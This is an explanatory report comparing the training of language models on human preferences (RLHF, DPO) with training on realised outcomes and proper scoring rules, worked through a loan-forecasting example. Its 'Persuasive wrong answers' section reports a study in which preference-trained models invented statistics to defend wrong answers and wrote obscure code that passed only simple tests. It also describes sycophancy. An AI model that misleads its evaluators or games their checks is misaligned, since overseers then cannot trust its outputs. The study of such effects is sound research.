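# Training language models on realised outcomes or on human preferences: which makes reliable specialists?

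## What are the two training signals?

Developers who want a language model to specialise in one job, such as forecasting events or assessing borrowers, usually start with a general-purpose model and train it further. That training needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. One common signal is human preference, where a person compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Another is the realised outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or the experiment worked. The two signals often agree, but they conflict when the answer a reader prefers differs from the one that later events support.

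### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers run the model over a vast collection of text and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each word that actually came next more probable. After this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

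Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more focused body of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply questions with finished answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. A lender might use old loan applications, each with a credit officer's written assessment. Somebody has to write every assessment, and the training treats each one as correct.

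In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer instead of being trained on a target answer. The answer is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert explains this with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, although nobody has shown it the correct sequence of switches. For a language model, the question corresponds to the room temperature and the answer to the switch, and the whole answer usually gets a single score. Training increases whatever the score measures, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the score comes from.

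### A choice today, an event in two years

Suppose a lender asks a model whether an applicant will repay, and seven in ten such applicants do. The model produces two answers, "will repay, no doubt" and "about 70% likely".

In a preference comparison, a person reads both answers and picks one the same day. The rater may know lending well and choose the second, or may choose the first because it seems clearer and more useful. Either way, the label contains no information about the loan's outcome, which isn't known yet. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores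 more highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater only preferred it to the other answer, and both may be wrong.

The realised outcome is whether the applicant has repaid or defaulted after two years, and it does not depend on how persuasive the advice sounded. However, the wait is long, and one loan is weak evidence of the advice's quality. If the applicant repays, as seven in ten do, the "no doubt" answer was closer to the event than the honest answer, "about 70% likely". The honest answer's advantage shows only over many applicants and under a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability.

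Silver and Sutton (2025) make the same distinction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrasting rewards based on "human prejudgement" with "grounded rewards", which come from the environment after the model has acted. They argue that prejudgement limits performance because a model cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. This is a position paper, and the limit is more a prediction about language models than a measurement. Human opinion can still count as an outcome if it reports a consequence. In one of the paper's examples, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe on paper does not. Clicks on an advertisement, the signal used to train Meta's AdLlama, are a borderline case because they are recorded events but also people's immediate reactions to a piece of text.

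### The source of the label and the form of the training

Training signals differ in whether the label comes from a judgement or an event, and in whether the training is pointwise or pairwise. Pointwise training teaches a model a value for each item, while pairwise training teaches it which of two items ranks higher. Discussions often conflate these two distinctions, although all four combinations exist. Human feedback usually comes in pairs and outcomes usually come one at a time, so comparing a typical preference-trained model with a typical outcome-trained one varies both the source of the label and the form of training.

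| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Label from a judgement** | Ratings: a rater gives "about 70% likely" four points out of five | Preference comparisons: a rater picks one of the two answers |
| **Label from an event** | Regression to outcomes: repayment counts as 1, default as 0, and each stated probability gets a score against that number | Pairs ranked by outcome: the answer closer to what happened ranks first |

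Whether judgements are collected as ratings or as comparisons seems to matter little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated the helpfulness of two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The NVIDIA team trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The model trained on ratings reached 93.0%. A plain pairwise model reached 91.5%, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences reached 92.7%. The two kinds of label did carry somewhat different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Training on the ratings first and the pairs afterwards gave 93.7%.

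Real outcomes can also supply the rankings for DPO, a training method devised for human preferences. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, took questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and had a model write two forecasts for each. Once the answer was known, they ranked the two forecasts by the distance |p − o| between the stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), then trained the model on these rankings with DPO. For one of their two models, the average Brier score (the squared difference between probability and outcome, where lower is better) fell to 0.197, compared with 0.212 for a control model trained on randomly ordered pairs. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

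In the loan example, though, that ranking puts "will repay, no doubt" above "about 70% likely" whenever the applicant repays, which is in seven pairs out of ten. The ranking records which forecast had the smaller error but not by how much, so losing one pair badly counts no more than winning another narrowly. One would expect this to make forecasts bolder. The results are consistent with that, although the experiment did not test this explanation. After training, the share of questions on which the model was almost exactly right (a Brier score below 0.05) rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, and the share on which it was badly wrong (above 0.5) rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

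In their next experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the same group (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the pointwise form, giving each forecast its own reward of −(p − o)², the Brier score with its sign reversed. This reward depends on the size of the error, and one confident miss can outweigh several confident hits.

### Mathematics and code as a neighbouring case

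Many current models also learn from a signal that resembles a realised outcome. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether its code passes a set of tests. As with the loan, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But the check takes seconds, while the loan's outcome takes two years, and a correct answer is always rewarded. Even the best possible loan forecast can score poorly in individual cases, because about three in ten applicants with a 70% chance of repaying will default.

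Even for code, a test result is not completely certain. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of learning from faulty checks, notes that test suites are incomplete, miss edge cases and sometimes reject a correct solution. A programmer can repair a bad test. But whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on chance, however carefully repayment is recorded, because the information needed to predict it with certainty did not exist when the borrower applied.

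The two training signals pose different learning problems. According to a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF is difficult because it requires estimating a hidden reward from noisy, inconsistent preferences, while RLVR is difficult because the answers that earn any reward are rare. Forecasting has the added difficulty that every reward reflects luck as well as skill. Turtel and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied a standard algorithm from mathematics training to forecasting and found that it could make forecasts extremely overconfident or reduce the output to gibberish.

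Delay is easier to handle, since developers can train on events that have already resolved. In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the model was given only news published before each forecast date, while a second, fixed model with access to later reports determined what had happened. The labels needed no human annotators, but they depended on the second model interpreting the news correctly. A lender could do much the same with loans from five years ago by giving the model each file as it stood on the day of application. The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. If a later collection notice were left in a file, the model would seem to predict a default that the file already revealed.

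### Specialists, reliability and sycophancy

In this report, a specialist is a model fine-tuned for one domain or one kind of judgement. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that models fine-tuned on highly specialised tasks predictably lose flexibility. For example, a model that assesses loan applications well may write poor rejection letters.

A reliable model should be accurate on cases outside its training data. Its confidence should also be calibrated, so that about 70% of the loan applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Researchers often measure miscalibration as expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every applicant the lender's average repayment rate would be well calibrated but could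 not distinguish one applicant from another. Finally, a reliable model's answers should not change with what the user hopes to hear.

A failure on that last count is called sycophancy, which means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgement to agree with or flatter the user. Sycophancy differs from overconfidence, although both can produce the same sentence. An overconfident model answers "will repay, no doubt" to everyone. A sycophantic model gives that answer to a lender who has mentioned liking the applicant, but answers "about 70% likely" to a neutral one. Telling the two failures apart requires asking about the same applicant twice and changing only the lender's attitude.

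### From Reddit summaries to live forecasts

In 2017 researchers used human choices to train programs that played Atari games, and by 2019 others had applied the method to language models. In OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, paid labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way outperformed one with 12 billion that had only imitated human-written summaries. The labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries drifted to the maximum length. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once the researchers controlled for length. Most of the gain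 therefore came from something other than length, but the models had also learned to favour longer summaries, which nobody had set out to teach them.

OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT in January 2022. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Labellers' preferences were also what the training had used, but OpenAI separately found that InstructGPT models made up facts less often. ChatGPT was trained in nearly the same way, and DPO, a simpler method with the same aim, followed in 2023.

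The practice of training language models on outcomes developed more gradually. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues had a model write several forecasts per question, used the actual results to select the best ones, and fine-tuned on those. Lambert's group coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that autumn, and DeepSeek popularised the method with its R1 model. The two Polymarket experiments of 2025 then replaced the mathematics checker with the outcomes of real-world events.

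By April 2026, models could also be trained on events that had not yet happened. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model new questions at 20:00 each day, stores its searches and forecasts, and collects the answers at 20:30 the next evening. It then computes the rewards and updates the model. Successive rounds improved both accuracy and calibration across three openly available models. The cycle can run daily because the questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, resolve within a day. A lender training a model this way on two-year loans would wait two years for the first update.

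## What does a model learn from human comparisons?

Human comparisons avoid the wait for real outcomes, because a reader can choose between two loan assessments in a few minutes. However, the truth of an answer affects training only if it affects the reader's choice.

### Collecting the pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs.

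According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so old data becomes less useful. Lambert reports that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Many teams avoid this expense by using another AI model to choose between answers, which matters for some of the evidence below.

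### From choices to scores

Written out, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is an answer's score, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

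Suppose 100 readers compare the two loan answers, and 60 choose "will repay, no doubt" over "about 70% likely". The average loss is smallest when σ(gap) is 0.6, which means a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

The choices determine only the gap between the two scores. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit them perfectly, and so do scores of 100.405 and 100. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states more generally that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. Two sound assessments can therefore have the same gap as two useless ones. The scores reflect only the relative appeal of answers to the same prompt, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes true or good enough to use.

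### From scores to a new model

The next step is to make high-scoring answers more frequent without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the new one. Training looks for the π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the answers y that the new model gives to a prompt x. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the new model diverges from the original. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted to, and because without it the new model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

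In practice developers approach the maximum with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The exact solution, though, has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The new model's probability for each answer is the old model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the strength of optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse, so a β of 5 here is 0.2 in their notation.

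In the loan example, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.405) = 1.5. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the confident one 60% of the time, as often as readers chose it. At β = 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the share rises to 88%. At β = 10, the model gives the confident answer 98% of the time, although readers chose it only 60% of the time.

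The final rate also depends on the starting rate. A model that initially gave the confident answer only 10% of the time would end at 46% with β = 5.

This calculation does not depend on whether loans are repaid. If three applicants in ten repaid instead of seven, and readers made the same choices, every number would stay the same. Actual repayment can affect the result only through the readers' choices. If readers knew lending well enough that only 40% chose "no doubt", the same β of 5 would lower the probability of that answer to 12%.

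### DPO and the missing ceiling

DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + (1/β) ln Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the two language models:

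loss = −ln σ( (1/β) ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − (1/β) ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Developers can run DPO as ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, which helps explain its popularity. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred open models trained with DPO on more than 200,000 pairs, and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models that used the method.

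The loan example is a good case for the method because each pair has 100 readers, and the 40 dissenters stop the gap from growing past 0.405. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the gap becomes. Only similar pairs with the opposite label, or an early end to training, then limit the gap. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the typical result "preference collapse", meaning that the model favours the chosen kind of answer more heavily than people do.

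### How far do readers agree?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per answer can account for people's choices. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert objects that this score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste all at once. Preferences can also be circular. If readers prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its tone and C to A for its detail, no set of scores for the three answers can reproduce their choices.

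The 60% can also combine two groups with opposite preferences. For example, 60 hurried readers might always choose "no doubt" while 40 credit officers always choose "about 70% likely". The fitted gap is still 0.405, and strong optimisation still moves the model towards the hurried readers' choice. Two readers picked at random would agree on this pair only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

Published figures on how far people agree depend heavily on the task. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on gathering preferences from ordinary users, describes preference data as "often noisy and inconsistent". Judgements of tone or usefulness have no correct answer to help people agree, but judgements differ even when a correct answer exists. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with Python experience whether programs were correct, and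 let them run tests. The correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Random disagreement between labellers mostly slows learning down. Their shared habits are a bigger problem because they add up across thousands of pairs. The best-known is a preference for length. OpenAI's summary labellers leaned towards longer summaries, and Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and others in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer, worse answers. Lambert also lists a preference for certain formatting, undue weight on an answer's opening words, and a preference for agreement with the user. According to Lambert, developers can detect and correct for length and formatting fairly easily because both are easy to measure.

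The evidence on confidence is less direct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites studies in which people tended to act on wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check right answers that sounded hesitant. Those studies looked at whether people relied on an answer, not which of two answers they preferred, but a rater with the same habit would pick an answer worded "no doubt" over one worded "about 70% likely".

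### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They had Llama 2 7B answer two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers trained both models with PPO, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

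The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program. Each group worked through a sample of 250 problems. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

| Reward in training | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
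|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: reward model fitted to pairwise choices from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions: reward model fitted to people's ratings of single arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests, a stand-in for human checking | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Only the first case used preference comparisons in the strict sense. Its reward model was trained on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The programming reward used no human labels, but it agreed with the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students agreed with one another.

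The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained coding model wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

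Carelessness does not explain the result. Judges spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' outputs, and with the Chatbot Arena reward, 76% of them made more errors when judging the trained model. The three-minute time limit probably explains part of the result, since few people can read such a passage that quickly. The models were also small by current standards.

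In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues changed little except the training signal. They trained the same starting models on true correctness, rewarding right answers and programs that passed all their tests. Correctness rose, and on a subset of 160 problems the models misled people far less. Judges' confidence also became better calibrated for programs. For the reading questions, the explanations were unconvincing and often left judges unsure, because the reward depended only on the answer. The experiment shows that the persuasiveness of the models trained on human preferences came from their reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Because the correctness reward came from an answer key, the experiment did not test delayed or chancy outcomes, such as whether a loan is repaid.

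More recent models show a milder version of the pattern. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through successive training stages. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, but the models' written reasoning did not become more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges accepted some wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. After reading Tülu's reasoning, they caught 71.7% of these errors at the SFT stage and 60.2% after DPO.

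Those judges were AI models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 undergraduates. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without seeing the model's reasoning and 81% with it, so the reasoning did not help them.

### Confidence before and after preference training

Most calibration studies measure the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which the user never sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that this probability can be well calibrated when the model's stated confidence ("I am 80% sure") is not, or the reverse. The results below therefore do not show directly whether a model will sound sure, for example by writing "no doubt".

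OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the model's calibration worsened after RLHF. Xiao and colleagues later found a calibration error (ECE) of between 14% and 20% on multiple-choice questions in four open models trained with RLHF or DPO. They had picked these models because their calibration was poor, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent, so the range does not describe preference-trained models in general. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions with correct answers cut the error to between 2% and 7%, and the models did about as well as before in preference tests.

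Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined the training stages separately. They tested four successive versions of Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers to which each version assigned a probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Version of the model | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong share of near-certain answers |
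|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

When the pre-trained model was nearly certain of an answer, it was right about 96% of the time. After each later stage of training, the model was nearly certain more often, and a smaller share of those answers were right. The paper's tables give inconsistent counts for some other models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. Preference training was one of several contributors. SFT had already raised the error rate fourfold, and RLVR, which checks answers against the truth, raised it again. Many open models rely on AI judges, so the effect of the DPO step can't be attributed to human taste without knowing who labelled the pairs.

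Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closer to isolating the effect of the loss function. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on the same tasks with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in mathematics training. For DPO, the chosen label was the correct one and the rejected label was wrong, so the training pairs did not reflect human preferences. The starting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.163. SFT reduced this to 0.034, DPO to 0.117 and GRPO to 0.135.

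DPO thus left the model much less calibrated than SFT did, even though every label was true. Xie and colleagues' explanation, which fits the formulas above, is that SFT rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in the data, while DPO rewards only the gap between two answers relative to the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that DPO's signal is local to each pair and "lacks global calibration across examples". DPO did not worsen the starting model's calibration, but that model, Qwen3-4B, had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

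It is hard to say whether the newest commercial models have the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### What comparisons can capture

A lender may need a model to write rejection letters as well as estimate probabilities. Each letter should be clear, courteous and relevant to the applicant's case, but no later event shows whether its tone was right. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when choosing the kinder of two replies or the clearer of two explanations. Comparisons can also teach a model to write better than the people who rate it, because people can often recognise a good letter that they could not write themselves.

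Models trained on human preferences can also be more truthful. On tasks that required the model to use only the text supplied, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison does not show how much the human rankings contributed. However, OpenAI did instruct labellers to consider truthfulness when ranking answers, and labellers can reward it where they are able to check it.

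Expert raters can catch mistakes that outcomes would reward. A credit officer may notice on the day of the application that an assessment overlooked a second mortgage. The officer's comparison will count against that careless assessment, although the outcome will count in its favour if the borrower happens to repay. Even the answer key in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment came from human judgement, with panels of three to five people deciding without a time limit which answers were correct. But time alone was not enough. The people who rated single arguments also had no time limit, and the model trained on their ratings became more misleading by about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena choices.

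## What does a model learn from observed outcomes?

A loan's outcome enters the training data as a 1 or a 0, never as a probability such as 70%, because probabilities can't be observed. A model can still learn to answer 70% for the right applicants, but only if the training uses a scoring rule that gives this answer the best average score for them.

### Why squared error teaches an average

Take all the applicants whose files look alike to the model, and suppose that 70% of them repay. If the model gives each of them the probability p, its squared error is (1 − p)² for those who repay and p² for those who default. The average of these is the expected Brier score:

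0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The average squared error is 0.21 at p = 0.7, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.30 at p = 1. At p = 1, the three large misses outweigh the seven small gains. The remaining 0.21 is due to chance, and no forecast based on these files can remove it.

The same reasoning applies to amounts. Squared error is smallest, on average, when the model predicts the mean of the outcomes that share the same input (the conditional average). Suppose seven borrowers in ten repay a $10,000 loan in full and the other three repay $2,000 before defaulting. Squared error trains the model to predict $7,600. No borrower repays that amount, but it is the right figure for pricing a thousand such loans. Absolute error is smallest at the median instead, which here is $10,000. If the model predicts the probability of full repayment, absolute error averages 0.42 for the correct prediction of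 70% and 0.30 for a prediction of 100%, so a model trained on absolute error learns to predict probabilities that are too extreme.

The average score also depends on the information the model uses. Suppose income divides these applicants into two equal groups, one repaying 90% of the time and the other 50%. A model that uses income can score 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 overall, compared with 0.21 for a model that ignores it. Both models are calibrated, but only the first gives the two groups different forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes proper scores as rewarding both calibration and sharpness, which means committing to a narrow range of outcomes.

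### Getting a number out of a language model

Developers can add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into one number, then train it on squared error. Unlike a reward model's scores, an output fitted to repayments corresponds to a real-world repayment rate, so 0.7 means that seven in ten borrowers repay.

A language model can also write the number as text, one digit at a time. Ordinary training raises the probability of the exact string and does not reward near misses, but the model still learns how often each string occurs. For the $10,000 loans, it would write "10000" about seven times in ten and "2000" about three times. The average of many sampled answers would be about $7,600, while the single most probable answer would be $10,000. Song and Bahri (2025) found in *Decoding-based Regression* that models writing numbers this way were about as accurate on standard regression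 tasks as models with an ordinary numerical output, and could also represent the full spread of possible values.

For yes-or-no outcomes, supervised fine-tuning needs only the word "repaid" or "defaulted" at the end of each old file. The loss is the logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. This score is also proper. For the loan, its expected value is 0.61 when the model forecasts a 70% chance of repayment, 0.69 at 50% and 1.39 at 99%, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. Software can read the probability of "repaid" directly from the model, but a person who sees only the word can't tell that 30% of such cases end in default.

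A proper score rewards a model for giving honest probabilities on the training data, but it does not guarantee that the probabilities will be accurate on new cases. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that routes court communications to the right office. They trained it on the logarithmic and Brier scores together, using known labels on public and invented documents. On choices from new invented documents, its average confidence was 86.5%, but its accuracy was 67.8%. They then applied a standard correction that rescales the model's confidence using a separate set of labelled cases, which lowered the average to 69.8%. The same correction made the probabilities worse on public datasets, so a lender who corrected a model on car loans could not assume that the correction would work for mortgages.

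### Reasoning first, scored later

The methods above train only the answer, but reinforcement learning can also train the reasoning that leads to it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using news questions prepared as in *Future-as-Label*. The model reads the news summaries for a question, such as whether a ceasefire will be signed by March, reasons in writing and ends with a number between 0 and 1. It makes eight attempts at each question. A formula scores each attempt by comparing its final number with the recorded outcome, and gives no credit for the reasoning itself, however sensible it looks.

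The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with a positive difference more likely. Suppose the reward is the Brier score and the model makes two attempts at the loan question, answering 60% in one and 90% in the other.

| | Reward for 60% | Reward for 90% | Push on the 90% attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays (7 in 10) | −0.16 | −0.01 | +0.075 |
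| Applicant defaults (3 in 10) | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.225 |

Most updates favour the 90% forecast, but each default pushes against it three times as hard as each repayment pushes towards it, so the average push is −0.015. Over many loans, training therefore favours the 60% forecast, which is closer to the true 70%.

This works only if each push keeps its size. The usual version of the algorithm divides each group's results by their spread, which in this example would turn every push into +1 or −1. Seven pushes towards 90% would then outweigh three towards 60%, and the model would learn to be overconfident even though the scoring rule is proper. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for a related reason, to keep the rewards on the scoring rule's own scale. They also left out the KL penalty, because it would have mixed the goal of forecasting well with that of staying close to the original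 model.

### Rewarding only the right answer

In mathematics training, a correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the same reward is used for loan predictions and an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, the answer "yes, the applicant will repay" gets 0.7 on average, whether the model adds "no doubt" or "but I am only 70% sure". Because the reward doesn't depend on the added words, they are determined by chance or by what the model learned earlier.

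This training makes the model's underlying probabilities less accurate. If "yes" is correct 70% of the time and the model answers "yes" with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which rises steadily until p = 1. Training therefore pushes a model that says "yes" 70% of the time towards saying it every time. This is why Antunes and colleagues expect such a reward to cause overconfidence. It may also explain why Tülu 3 was more often nearly certain of wrong answers after its RLVR stage.

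Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a small change. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the answer "yes" on the loan, the average is 0.49 − (q − 0.7)², so the model does best by stating 70%. The answer "no" earns at most 0.09, with a confidence of 30%. More generally, an answer with a chance a of being right earns a² when the model states its confidence honestly, so the most probable answer always earns the most.

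The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. If a lender asked an open question, such as which of fifty firms will default first, a model rewarded on the Brier term alone could get a perfect score by naming a firm that had already closed and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty would bring back part of this problem. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then score 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, on average, while naming the closed firm with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues therefore prove their result for scoring rules with a bounded penalty.

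In the experiments, ordinary correctness training made calibration worse, and adding the Brier term improved it with no loss of accuracy. The experiments changed the reward and kept the rest of the training similar, so they are good evidence about the reward's effect. But the answers were already known when the model trained, so luck played a much smaller part than it does in lending.

### Five proper scores compared

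In theory, the choice of proper scoring rule should not matter, because the same forecast gets the best expected score under all of them. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same 7,076 questions about news events. They trained each copy for 200 steps with the same optimiser and settings, and changed only the scoring rule. They then had each copy make five forecasts for each of 965 other questions.

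The scoring rules differ in which errors they penalise most. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, twice the penalty for a forecast of 10%. The Brier penalties for the same forecasts are 0.98 and 0.81, a much smaller relative difference. The spherical score also changes smoothly across the range. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to errors around 50%.

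The last column below is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not.

| Reward in training | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
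| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
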